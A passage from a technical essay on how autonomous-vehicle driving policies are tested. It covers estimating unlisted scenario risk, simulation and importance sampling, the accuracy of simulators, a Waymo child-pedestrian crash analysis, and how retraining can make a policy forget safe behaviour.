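where *U* is the risk from everything not on the list. Engineers who follow ISO 26262 already rate hazards by exposure, severity and controllability, which is how well the people involved could still prevent the harm.

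Suppose a car cuts in every 10 miles, the policy crashes once in a million cut-ins, and one in a hundred of those crashes kills someone. Cut-ins then cause 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about a tenth of the total rate for human drivers. Now suppose the car comes across a person lying in the road once in 10 million miles, hits them one time in ten, and kills half of those it hits. That adds 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, five times as many as cut-ins cause, even though the car meets this scenario a million times less often.

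A developer that left out the rarer of these two scenarios could truthfully claim to have tested more than 99.999% of the encounters, while missing the scenario that accounts for five-sixths of the deaths. Coverage figures are therefore hard to interpret unless the developer says whether they refer to scenarios, encounters or risk.

In 2023, after an injury crash between a Cruise car and a fire truck, California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its active fleet (Koopman, 2024). A smaller fleet drives fewer miles and so encounters fewer dangerous scenarios of every kind, including the unlisted ones. This reduces total harm, though not the risk per mile, and the regulator can do it without knowing what is wrong.

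### Estimating what the list leaves out

Developers can look for gaps by comparing the list of scenarios with the operational design domain. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) ask whether scenarios collected from driving data cover all relevant aspects of that domain. If the domain includes rain and tunnels, the collection should too. This comparison is useful, but people also write the description of the domain, and they may omit the same things from it that they left off the list.

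Statistics offers a way to estimate the size of the gap without knowing what is in it. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces the method to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who worked on it while trying to break the German Enigma cipher. Suppose that a log contains *n* encounters, sorted into types, and that *N*₁ of the types appear exactly once. Then the chance that the next encounter belongs to a type not in the log is about

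*N*₁/*n*.

To see why, we can remove one encounter from the log at random and look for its type among the others. The type will be missing only if it appeared once in the full log, which is true for *N*₁ of the *n* encounters. So *N*₁/*n* is the chance that the removed encounter is of a type not found in the rest of the log. Because the rest of the log is one encounter shorter, this estimate is slightly too high, on average, for the full log. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) examines this bias, which is tiny in a long log.

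Take an invented log of a million encounters in which 200 types appear once. The estimate is 200 ÷ 1,000,000, or one encounter in 5,000. That sounds small. But if the car has one encounter per mile, and one in 10,000 encounters with an unseen type is fatal, the unlisted part of the risk is

*U* = 1/5,000 × 1/10,000 = 2 deaths per 100 million miles,

nearly twice the human rate from all causes. To bring *U* down to 0.1, no more than one in 200,000 encounters with unseen types could be fatal.

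It is hard to show that a policy handles novelty that well. The developer could check how the policy did each time a type of situation first appeared. If there were 5,000 such cases and no deaths, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of deaths at 3 in 5,000, which is over a hundred times too high. Good and Turing's method gives a decent estimate of how often the car will meet something new, but it doesn't estimate how those encounters will turn out.

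A type that has come up only once or twice isn't well tested either. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which concerns machine learning in general, extends the estimate to types with too few examples. If the invented log also has 150 types that appear twice and 100 that appear three times, the chance that the next encounter belongs to a type seen fewer than three times is about

(200 + 2 × 150 + 3 × 100) ÷ 1,000,000,

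or one in 1,250. That is four times the chance of meeting a completely unseen type.

### Who decides what counts as a type

These estimates assume that the encounters are independent draws from the same traffic the car will face later. Developers can't use a summer log from Phoenix to estimate how often something new will happen in Boston in January. The estimates also depend on how someone has sorted the logged encounters into categories.

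The same log can produce very different estimates of the unseen share, depending on how finely encounters are divided into types. If "a vehicle cuts in" is a single type, a truck that cuts in while a mattress slides off its roof counts as the same type as any other cut-in. With a few types this broad, none will appear only once, and the estimate will be zero. If every combination of speed, colour and weather is a separate type, almost every encounter will be the only one of its kind, and the estimate will be close to 100%.

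Developers should therefore define the scenario types before they count them, and make each type narrow enough that the policy behaves similarly throughout it. This is difficult with a learned policy because nobody knows in advance which differences between situations will change the network's behaviour. Do, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SPHINX*, point out that two collisions can look alike even though one comes from recognising another vehicle too late and the other from accelerating too confidently. A list sorted by what happens on the road can put both under one type, and a developer who fixes one problem may think it has fixed both.

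Hauer and colleagues tried to determine when to stop collecting driving data. They treat this as a coupon collector's problem, like working out how many packets of football stickers someone must buy to complete the album. They add a hypothetical undiscovered scenario type to the known ones, give it a probability, and simulate how many encounters it takes to see every type at least once.

Hauer and colleagues give an example using an invented distribution for motorway driving, with 45 known scenario types. If one type is missing from the list and makes up one encounter in 10,000, a developer needs to record 46,561 encounters to have a 99% chance of seeing every type. The invented log has 50,000, so Hauer and colleagues call the list complete for types at least that common. For a type ten times rarer, the developer would need 512,982 encounters and would have to keep collecting.

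The number of known types hardly affects these results, because the rarest one takes by far the longest to find. The rule of three, with 4.6 in place of 3 for 99% confidence, gives almost the same answers. At one encounter per mile, being 99% sure of finding a type that comes up once in 100 million miles would again take an enormous distance, about 460 million miles. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would encounter a type that makes up one encounter in 100,000 about 40 times a week, even though the list in the example was "complete" without it.

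Hauer and colleagues acknowledge that their method has limits. It requires independent encounters, someone has to choose the probability of the missing type, and more data from flat country is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains. They also note that one of their distributions comes from real American data that earlier researchers had sorted into six types by hand, so no new type could have appeared in it.

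### A tail that testing barely shortens

A developer could accept that the list is incomplete and simply fix each surprise as it comes up. Whether that works depends on how many different surprises there are. Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary cases, both starting with one unsafe surprise per million miles. In one there are 100 kinds of surprise, and in the other there are 100,000, each much rarer. The developer tests for a billion miles and fixes everything it sees:

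| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen during the test | Practically all | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | Far longer than before, if the fixes work | 1.01 million miles |
| Share of surprises seen only once | Almost none | About 99% |

In the second case, roughly a thousand successful repairs improve safety by about 1%. The failures follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which there are so many kinds of rare event that together they make up a large share of the total. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that such a tail could defeat any simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing.

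Developers could tell the two cases apart using the bottom row of the table, which follows from his numbers and is the Good-Turing estimate applied to surprises alone. Fixing a fleet's surprises will help a lot if most are repeats, but if nearly all are new, the developer should expect little from the next thousand fixes. Developers have the data to calculate this figure, and it would be more informative than another total of miles driven.

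Koopman's numbers are illustrative, and he assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. A network that learns to handle a fallen ladder may well handle a fallen bicycle better too. Even if every fix also removed nine related kinds, the distance between surprises would rise only to about 1.1 million miles.

Restricting the domain is more promising because it can remove surprises that nobody has thought of. Menzel and colleagues note that engineers describing scenarios for a motorway system need words for the weather, but the weather may be irrelevant to a system that parks cars in a garage. A developer who limits the system to the garage avoids every surprise involving snow without listing them.

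The restriction can't exclude every surprise, though, because some can happen on any street. It lowers the rate of surprises per mile only if it excludes a larger share of the surprises than of the miles. If a tenth of the miles contain half of the surprises, leaving them out raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.8 million, which is much better than a thousand repairs achieved. The rate doesn't change if the restriction leaves out half of the miles and they contain half of the surprises.

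Koopman points out in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that a surprise can be a new combination of ordinary things. A pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign are all familiar. If the pole is fixed in the ground and the pedestrian is leaning on it, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross, and then drive on. If the pedestrian is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign around. Even 100 familiar elements can form 161,700 groups of three. Most of these groups will never matter, but nobody can check them all to find the ones that do.

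The Cruise crash of October 2023 combined events that could each appear on a scenario list: a collision between another vehicle and a pedestrian, a person in the robotaxi's path, and a stop at the side of the road. Pulling over is usually sensible after a crash, but here it was dangerous because the pedestrian was under the car. Separate tests of avoiding pedestrians and of pulling over could both have gone well without revealing the problem.

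Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, and argues that if a car makes a mistake without an equipment defect, it has by definition met an edge case. That seems too broad because, as Do and colleagues observe, a policy can detect the relevant object and still fail by giving more weight to something else in the scene. More examples may help, but the mistake alone doesn't prove that the training data had too few.

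He also argues that robotaxis currently need remote assistants outside tightly restricted operation. People are good at improvising in odd situations, so this is a reasonable way to handle some of the rare ones. But the car has to detect that it needs help, and learned systems tend to be overconfident in the situations their training covered least. An assistant may also need tens of seconds to understand the scene, which is too long if someone has just stepped into the road.

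### Passing the hard test and failing the easy one

Engineers in other fields often save effort by testing only the worst case. If a bridge holds a 40-tonne truck, nobody needs to test it with a 10-tonne one. If driving policies worked like this, a developer could test the shortest avoidable cut-in, skip the longer ones, and have far fewer than ten billion cases to test.

If a car following a simple written rule such as "go if the gap is longer than 30 metres" gets through one gap safely, it will also get through a longer one, as long as it carries out the manoeuvre in the same way each time. A neural network might accelerate hard into a 30-metre gap and get through, then accelerate gently into a 40-metre gap and get hit. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the policy will handle the longer gap at least as well as the shorter one.

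Li and colleagues tested for this in simulation. They used eight openly available autopilots, four modular and four end-to-end AI systems, in merges, lane changes and two kinds of intersection. In each test, the automated car had to give way to a vehicle approaching at the speed limit and had a stationary vehicle further along its route. From the car's acceleration and braking, they estimated the shortest distances to the other vehicles at which it could safely go first. They then moved those vehicles further away, which makes the task easier because every manoeuvre that was safe before is still safe.

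All four AI autopilots failed some easier test cases after passing harder ones. Each had these failures in one or two of the four scenario types, at rates of 1.7% to 7.3% of the test cases in that type. The highest rate was MILE's at intersections with traffic lights. Apollo was the only modular system with such failures, which occurred in 3.9% of its lane-change tests.

This is some evidence that end-to-end systems are more prone to the problem, though eight autopilots are a small sample. The modular systems were not clearly safer overall, since one of them, LGSVL, failed on safety from all four starting states tested at traffic lights. The study did not include Waymo's or Tesla's cars, so its percentages are not estimates for them. The results still show that a developer can't assume its own policy is free of such failures.

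Most failures in the study were less surprising. The car went when it should have waited, in situations close to the point where going also becomes safe. At intersections with yield signs, one AI system failed this way in 71.5% of cases. A developer that concentrates on borderline cases would find these failures quickly, but would be much less likely to find failures in easier cases because it would have little reason to look there.

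Li and colleagues also found that an autopilot could complete a manoeuvre but fail when started partway through it. In one test, Apollo braked from 30 metres per second. When it instead started braking at 27.5 metres per second, it needed 26 metres more than it had used after slowing to that speed in the first test. Seven of the eight autopilots braked inconsistently in this way, and all eight accelerated inconsistently. In one example, the Carla autopilot crossed an intersection safely but crashed when the researchers restarted it from a position and speed it had passed through during that run.

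They recommend designing autopilots so that success in a hard case carries over to easier ones, but find it difficult to imagine how anyone could guarantee this for an end-to-end system. Without that guarantee, developers have to test easy cases as well. If a policy fails 2% of them, about 150 random tests give a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. If it fails one in a million, developers need about 3 million tests for the same chance. They could not stage that many on a test track, so they have to search for failures in simulation.

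## Finding rare failures in simulation and estimating how often they occur

Developers use simulators to search for situations in which the car crashes and to estimate how often it would crash in ordinary driving. Estimating is harder, because a search only has to find a failure worth fixing, while an estimate has to weight each kind of failure by how often it would occur on the road. Both depend on how closely the simulator resembles real traffic, which is hardest to check for severe crashes because they provide the least data.

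### Replays, reacting traffic and generated worlds

In log replay, the developer feeds a recording from the road to a new release and looks at the path it plans. The sensor data are real, including glare and spray, and a developer can run millions of recorded miles through every new release. But the recording stays accurate only while the new release does roughly what the recorded car did. Suppose the new release drives 2 metres per second slower than the recorded car for three seconds, which puts it 6 metres further back. If another driver was following 5 metres behind the recorded car, the replay shows a collision that a real driver would probably have prevented by slowing down.

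Replay can also hide a crash. If a driver in the recording braked to let the car merge, that driver brakes in every replay, even if the new release gives no sign that it is about to merge.

Closed-loop simulation avoids this by computing what the sensors would detect from the car's new position and letting the simulated road users react. It can show, for instance, whether braking for one hazard gets the car hit from behind. But those reactions come from a model of how people behave, and a developer who makes the simulated drivers too attentive will count too few crashes.

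In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) used simulation to estimate what would have happened if Waymo's safety drivers had not taken over from the software. Their record for 2019 covers 6.1 million miles on public roads and 47 contacts, of which only 18 actually happened and the other 29 were simulated.

The newest approach is the learned world model, a neural network trained on large amounts of recorded driving to generate sensor data. In 2025 Wayve, a British developer, published GAIA-2, which generates matching video for several cameras and lets engineers specify the weather, the road layout and other vehicles' movements. In February 2026 Waymo announced a world model built on Genie 3, a general-purpose system from its sister company Google DeepMind. Waymo's model generates lidar data as well as video, and its demonstrations included an elephant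 in the road and a tornado.

With a world model, developers can test a policy in situations that no test car has recorded, such as an elephant on the road. But generating a situation doesn't show how often it occurs in real traffic, so these tests can't produce a crash rate unless someone supplies the frequencies from another source.

### Fatal crashes with a different driver

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. Before Waymo ran its simulations, an outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police records, photographs and, in some cases, the vehicles' own data recorders. The firm didn't know that the client was Waymo or what the reconstructions were for.

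The researchers excluded roads with speed limits above 45 mph and didn't try to replace motorcyclists or truck drivers. That left 72 crashes with 91 drivers to replace, one at a time. Of these drivers, 52 had started the conflict with an unexpected action, and the other 39 had to respond to such an action.

When the researchers put the software in the original driver's place, they shifted the Waymo's timing so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted to the other. Otherwise, if the original driver had been speeding, a Waymo that kept to the limit would reach the junction later and might miss the crash by luck. They started the Waymo far enough back that the other vehicle was out of sensor range, and they never let the other driver brake or swerve, even if the real one had. They ran every case five times and kept the worst result.

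Waymo's software succeeded in every case where it took the role of the driver who started the conflict, but this only required it to stay in its lane, stop at red lights and yield when turning. A failure to do so would have been alarming. The cases are also a poor basis for estimating a failure rate. Even if they were a random sample, 52 successes out of 52 would only put the upper limit on that rate at about 6%.

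The responding role is more informative. The software avoided 32 of the 39 crashes, 20 of them without hard braking or swerving. It made four others less severe, all involving a vehicle that turned left across its path. In the best of these, the impact speed fell from 39 mph to 13 mph and the predicted chance of serious injury fell from 11% to 0.7%. In the worst, the speed fell only from 43 mph to 35 mph and the predicted chance of serious injury from 48% to 37%. In the remaining three crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, much as it had hit the original car.

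Scanlon and colleagues, all Waymo staff, write that nobody should treat the study as a comprehensive estimate of safety. They also warn that judging the system by so few crashes would risk tuning its design to those crashes. Every crash with a recorded road condition happened on a dry road, and the software dated from February 2021, so the results don't show how the current release would perform in the rain.

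### A model of an attentive driver

Police reported that many of the original drivers in Chandler were impaired, so Waymo's attentive-driver model, NIEON, is a stricter standard than those drivers. According to Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022), no real person is as consistently attentive as NIEON.

The hard part of building such a model is deciding when the driver's reaction time begins. The starting point is clear when a ball bounces into the road, but not when a car slowly drifts out of its lane. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains the solution that Johan Engström and colleagues at Waymo proposed in 2022. They measure reaction time from when the evidence first contradicts what the driver expected, and the driver acts once enough of this surprising evidence has built up. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) notes that people respond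 faster when a conflict escalates faster.

In Waymo's tests this becomes a straight line,

response time = *a* + *b* × ramp-up time,

where the ramp-up time runs from the start of the surprising event to its end. Waymo's researchers fit *a* and *b* to recordings of real drivers who had their eyes on the road. With invented values of 0.4 seconds for *a* and 0.7 for *b*, the model driver would respond to a child's sudden dash lasting 0.3 seconds after about 0.6 seconds, and to a two-second drift after 1.8. Lowering *a* makes the model driver quicker and the test stricter.

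Waymo also tested this model on the Chandler crashes. Sixteen called for an emergency manoeuvre, after excluding three rear-end crashes and 20 that the Waymo avoided by ordinary careful driving. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, report that the Waymo prevented 12 of the 16 and the model driver prevented 10. The Waymo reduced serious injury risk by 93% and the model driver by 84%. A difference of two crashes is weak evidence that the Waymo is better, though it also had the lower injury risk in each case.

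Waymo applies the same idea to thousands of situations in the collision avoidance tests it uses to approve releases. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022), engineers combine types of road user, manoeuvre and road layout, check the list against crash databases, and add conflicts that Waymo's own cars have encountered. Most of the sensor data comes from a test track, where staff act out each situation at safe distances or with mannequins. Engineers then move the other vehicles closer in software to create an emergency. If a situation is too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as one involving light rail, they simulate the sensor data as well.

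To pass, the software must have no more collisions and no more serious injury events than the model driver. This must hold within each group of similar conflicts, across all conflicts with vehicles, and across all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. A collision with another vehicle counts as a serious injury event if the predicted chance of serious injury is at least 5%. The threshold is 1.5% for a child on foot and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Waymo uses a quicker model driver for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists.

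The simulator tries braking, swerving left and swerving right for the model driver, and keeps whichever turns out best. This gives the model driver an advantage over any attentive person, who has to choose without knowing the outcome.

The tests aren't designed to produce a crash rate. Kusano and colleagues attach no frequencies to the scenarios, so a common conflict and a very rare one can count equally. They also avoid collecting many scenarios that are easy or impossible for the model driver to survive, because these don't help distinguish a quick driver from a slow one. This is an efficient way to test reactions, but it would seldom expose the failures that Li and colleagues found, where an autopilot passed a hard case and then failed an easier one. Waymo uses other methods to look for such failures, including simulations of whole deployments.

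The tests also end too early to catch some consequences. For example, Waymo doesn't use them to estimate the risk that a third vehicle hits the car after it swerves into the next lane to avoid a cyclist. A policy that swerved or stopped abruptly whenever a situation was uncertain could therefore do fairly well on these tests.

### The collision in Santa Monica

Waymo has used the same model to defend its software after a real crash. On 23 January 2026, one of its cars hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car was empty and travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, according to federal investigators' preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl had got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front.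 Her injuries were minor.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The difference matters because a car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14 mph.

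The claim depends on how much sooner the Waymo braked. If both drivers brake at 7 metres per second squared, the human in Waymo's model starts braking about 0.3 seconds after the Waymo did. It is quite believable that a computer would react that much sooner.

But the model leaves out what a person might have done before the girl appeared. Scanlon and colleagues state that NIEON copies the Waymo's behaviour, including its speed, until the conflict starts. The imaginary human therefore also drives past the queue of school traffic at 17 mph. Koopman objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a careful driver would already have slowed down, since a child stepping out between vehicles is an ordinary event at school drop-off time. He also told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that such a driver might have taken another route.

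A rough calculation supports him. Braking at a given rate over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. The Waymo slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph before it reached the girl, a reduction of 17² − 6² = 253 mph². Stopping from 15 mph requires a reduction of 15² = 225 mph², so the same car at 15 mph, reacting and braking in the same way, would have stopped just short of her. A 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet before the crash site.

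If the Waymo took half a second to react and the model human 0.8 seconds, a person who had slowed to 13 mph before seeing the girl would have stopped in time. Slowing by 4 mph would therefore have helped her more than the computer's quicker reaction did. This assumes that she came into view at the same distance, which may not be true, since a slower car would have arrived a moment later.

No outside body has publicly checked the 14 mph figure. Peer reviewers can assess how a model works in general, but they didn't review its use in this crash. Waymo's post doesn't say when the girl became visible or give the assumed response time. It also gives no range around the 14 mph, although attentive people differ in how fast they react. Missy Cummings told Axios that Waymo should release the video, which would also show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

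The NTSB has footage from the car and from a school camera, but it didn't assess the claim in its preliminary findings and had not determined a probable cause by early September. NHTSA's notice *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened a separate investigation into whether the car showed appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time. NIEON can't be used to answer that question because it takes the car's approach speed as given.

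### A billion runs for one number

To estimate a crash rate, a developer has to simulate traffic in its natural proportions instead of choosing hard cases. Suppose that each run is a short random stretch of driving, and that the car fails with probability *p*. After *n* runs with *k* failures, the estimate is *k*/*n*. The count *k* averages *np* and typically varies by about √(*np*), so the typical error as a share of the true value is

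√(*np*) ÷ *np* = 1/√(*np*).

For a typical error of 10%, *np* must be 100, so

*n* = 100/*p*.

The developer needs about 100 failures to estimate the failure rate, however rare failures are. If the car fails once in ten million runs, that takes about a billion runs. At 30 seconds each, those runs add up to about 950 years of driving, or five weeks on 10,000 simulators running in real time. The developer would have to repeat this for every release, and almost all of the computing would be spent on runs without a failure.

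### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling reduces the work by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur. The developer then gives each run a weight to undo the exaggeration. If *f*(*x*) is the natural probability of a situation *x* and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the altered simulation, the weight is

*w*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)/*q*(*x*).

A situation that the developer has made a thousand times more common gets a weight of one-thousandth. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the number of all runs:

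*p̂* = (1/*n*) Σ *w*(*x_i*), summed over the runs that fail.

This gives the right answer on average as long as *q*(*x*) is above zero for every situation in which the car can fail. Each dangerous situation then contributes its natural probability, because *q*(*x*) × *f*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) = *f*(*x*).

In the ideal case the saving is enormous. Suppose the altered simulation makes the car fail in 1% of runs instead of one in ten million, and every failure has the same weight, 1/100,000. After 10,000 runs the developer has about 100 failures, and the estimate is

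100 × 1/100,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1 in 10 million.

A hundred failures again give a typical error of about 10%, so 10,000 runs have done the work of a billion.

Real weights are seldom equal. If 99 of the failures have the same weight and the last has a weight 100 times as large, that single run supplies about half of the estimate. The estimate is only about as reliable as one based on four equally weighted failures. A developer who reports the number of simulated failures without the spread of their weights can make an estimate look far more reliable than it is.

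A worse problem arises when the altered simulation leaves out one kind of failure. Suppose the developer makes sudden cut-ins more common, and the policy fails in cut-ins once in ten million natural runs. It also crashes four times in ten million because it doesn't recognise a cyclist who has fallen over, but the altered simulation contains no fallen cyclists. The true rate is five in ten million, but after 10,000 runs the estimate is one in ten million, with a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 1.2.

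The estimate is five times too low, and the results alone don't show this. More runs make the error more misleading, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong number.

Mixing in some natural traffic satisfies the condition on *q*, but only formally. If one run in ten comes from natural traffic, the chance of seeing a fallen-cyclist crash in 10,000 runs is about 1 in 2,500, so the developer will nearly always get the same false result. If the crash does appear, its weight is about 10, and the estimate jumps to 1 in 1,000, which is far too high. The method can measure failures that the developer knows how to provoke, but a low estimate is no evidence that the policy is free of failures missing from the scenario list.

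### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing gives up on the rate and concentrates on finding failures. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed it for aircraft collision avoidance in 2015, and Mark Koren and colleagues applied it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing in 2018. A search program controls the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensors. At each step *t* it chooses a disturbance *x_t* with natural probability *P*(*x_t*), and it tries to maximise

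Σ_t log *P*(*x_t*), on condition that the run ends in a collision.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the search looks for the most probable way to make the car crash. A crash caused by a pedestrian hesitating slightly while a sensor is slightly wrong scores better than one caused by a pedestrian sprinting in front of the car. The program uses reinforcement learning or a related method to learn from each attempt which disturbances bring the car closer to a crash.

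Searching for the likeliest failure is a good way to give engineers something plausible to fix, but it reveals little about the overall probability of failure. Suppose the likeliest failure has a probability of one in a billion. If there are a million other ways to fail, each half as likely, the car will crash about once in 2,000 runs. Developers also can't estimate the failure rate by dividing the number of failures found by the number of runs, because the search program steers the runs towards failures.

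Anthony Corso and colleagues reported in 2019 that such searches tend to find crashes no car could avoid, and to find the same kind repeatedly. They got more varied and useful failures by building knowledge about driving into the search. Do and colleagues point out that the search still can't go beyond the parameters someone has defined, and that programs that generate hard scenarios may exploit loopholes in the simulator. A "failure" found this way can be just a breakdown in the simulated physics.

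### Traffic trained to cause trouble

In a 2021 paper in *Nature Communications*, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan tried to search aggressively for failures while still getting an unbiased estimate of how often they occur. They trained the vehicles around the test car to make dangerous manoeuvres, and used importance sampling to correct the estimate for this.

The obvious way to do it, altering every vehicle's behaviour all the time, ruins the weights. Each altered decision has its own weight, and the weight of the whole run is their product. Take 20 vehicles that each make 300 decisions, or 6,000 in all, and let each decision's weight vary by only 5%. The variation compounds to

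(1 + 0.05²)⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 3 million,

and the developer needs about that many times more runs to reach the same precision. Feng and colleagues therefore left the traffic natural almost everywhere and altered a vehicle's behaviour only at critical moments. With three altered decisions instead of 6,000, the same calculation gives 1.008, so the weights cost almost nothing. In simulated highway driving the method cut the required testing by several orders of magnitude.

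Training simulated agents to provoke failures is difficult because dangerous events are rare, which also makes testing difficult. Liu and Feng call this problem the "curse of rarity". Nearly all driving data contain no information about dangerous events, and traffic has too many variables for anyone to list the dangerous combinations instead.

In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Feng and colleagues dealt with this by deleting the uneventful moments from the training data and joining up the dangerous ones. They then tested a real automated car on a highway track and an urban track, using the trained traffic as simulated surroundings. This made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with natural traffic. At the top of that range, a billion runs would again shrink to 10,000.

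These results are impressive, and probably the best published answer to how much computation plain simulation takes. But the rate is unbiased only with respect to the researchers' model of natural traffic, which they built from recorded driving. The troublemakers are all vehicles, so they provoke failures caused by other drivers' manoeuvres but not, for example, a failure to recognise a fallen cyclist. The 2021 method finds the critical moments using a simple stand-in for the car under test. A learned policy with a weakness that the stand-in doesn't share could fail at moments the method treats as safe.

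### How far a simulator matches the road

Running more simulations reduces random error but not the error caused by an inaccurate simulator. If the true crash rate is *b* times the simulated rate, more runs don't change *b*. Measuring *b* directly would require enough real crashes for a comparison, and collecting those would take the road mileage that simulation was supposed to save. Developers therefore check the simulator's parts separately.

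Kusano and colleagues criticise earlier simulators that ignored perception errors or reduced them to a single correction factor. Waymo's reconstructions of fatal crashes simulated the sensors' range, field of view and delays, and its collision avoidance tests use mostly recorded data with the real noise left in. This makes it harder for a policy to pass because its perception is better in simulation than on the road. Small differences between simulated and real sensor data may still matter for a learned policy, because nobody knows which details of an image its output depends on.

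Simulated people are harder to check. A developer can compare their speeds, gaps and braking with recorded traffic, but a model can match the averages and still leave out the unusual behavior that leads to crashes. Suppose a certain crash happens only when the policy pulls out too early and the approaching driver is looking at a phone. If the simulated drivers never look at phones, the simulated rate of that crash is zero. Scanlon and colleagues made every driver unresponsive, which is a cautious choice when studying a single crash but would greatly exaggerate a crash rate.

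The most direct way to check a simulator is to run the same test in simulation and on a track. Waymo does this with some of its simulated tests to see whether the outcomes agree. Daniel Fremont and colleagues published such a comparison in 2020, using a car that ran the Apollo software. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and of those that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. The tests were few and the simulator is now old. That agreement is good enough for choosing which cases to try on a track, but if one in 15 safe results can be wrong, simulation alone can't support a claim about one failure in ten million.

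Newer simulators do much better on ordinary driving. Waabi, a Canadian company that develops self-driving trucks, said in 2025 that its simulator was 99.7% realistic, based on how closely a simulated truck's movement matched a real one's. An error of 0.3% hardly matters on an open highway, but the figure describes typical driving. A simulator could score that well and still be wrong about most crashes, because crashes make up such a tiny share of driving.

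This problem is worse for learned world models. They learn from recorded driving, which contains hardly any fatal crashes, so they have to extrapolate in the moments before an impact. A generated pedestrian may look convincing but move in a way that no person would. When Waymo announced its world model, it gave striking examples but no figure for how often a policy would have the same outcome in the generated world as in the real one. Until developers publish such figures, a failure in a generated test is better evidence than a pass.

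Training and testing a policy in the same simulator adds a further bias, because an error in the simulator can teach the policy a dangerous behavior and also hide the danger in testing. Suppose simulated drivers always brake when the car cuts in front of them, while one real driver in 5,000 doesn't. Reinforcement learning will teach the policy to cut in, because doing so saves time and never causes a simulated crash. A billion test runs in the same simulator will then show no crashes from cutting in, though on the road it would cause one crash in every 5,000 attempts.

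Safety results that rest on simulation alone call for caution. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) reports 48% fewer safety incidents across 1,708 closed-loop scenarios after correcting a policy's actions in dangerous states. That is good evidence of an improvement in those simulations. But even if a policy had no failures in 1,708 random scenarios, that would only show that its failure rate is probably below about 1 in 570, before any allowance for differences between the simulator and the road.

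Developers can reduce the bias by keeping a second simulator for final tests, one that models road users from different data and is never used to train the policy. They can also make predictions that they can soon check against real driving. If the simulator predicts 40 hard stops per 10,000 miles in a new city and the fleet records 80, the developer knows within days that something is wrong. A correct prediction is weaker evidence than a failed one, since a simulator can get hard stops right and still be wrong about fatal crashes.

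## Why a policy can return to a fatal error it had learned to avoid

When a simulator or a road log reveals a fatal error, the developer usually corrects it by training the policy further. The correction may work at first but not last, because later training changes the same weights. Researchers use the term "catastrophic forgetting" when a neural network loses something it had learned as it trains on other data. "Catastrophic" refers to how much the network loses, not to crashes, but a driving policy can lose the behaviour that was preventing a crash.

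### How success removes the lesson

A policy might at first pull out in front of fast motorcycles. It loses points for each crash in simulation, and training changes its weights until it waits. After that, its training runs hardly ever include such a crash. They do include thousands of cars, and the policy earns points for using shorter gaps between them. Many of the weights that affect how it responds to cars also affect how it responds to motorcycles, so each of these updates slightly changes its behavior around motorcycles too. With few new motorcycle crashes to correct these changes, the policy may eventually pull out in front of a motorcycle again.

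A network can handle situations it has never seen because it shares weights between similar ones. This sharing also makes it forget, because training on one situation changes weights that it uses in others, including those where it had learned to avoid a fatal error. A lookup table with a separate entry for every situation wouldn't forget this way, since an entry changes only when its situation comes up, but no table could list every traffic situation.

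A crude model shows what to expect. Let *q* be the share of training examples that contain the danger. Suppose each of them raises the policy's caution by *a*, and each of the others lowers it by *b* as a side effect. The average change per example is

*qa* − (1 − *q*)*b*,

which is positive only if *q* is above *b*/(*a* + *b*). If a dangerous example pushes 999 times as hard as an ordinary one, the threshold is one in 1,000. When crashes are more common than that, the policy becomes more careful. When they are rarer, it becomes less careful, until they come back. The crash rate therefore settles near one in 1,000 instead of falling to zero, and a heavier penalty lowers that level without removing it.

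Ordinary driving also reinforces many kinds of caution, in which case *b* is zero or negative and the policy doesn't forget them. Forgetting is a worry when ordinary driving trains the policy to be less cautious about a danger.

### A hill with a cliff at the top

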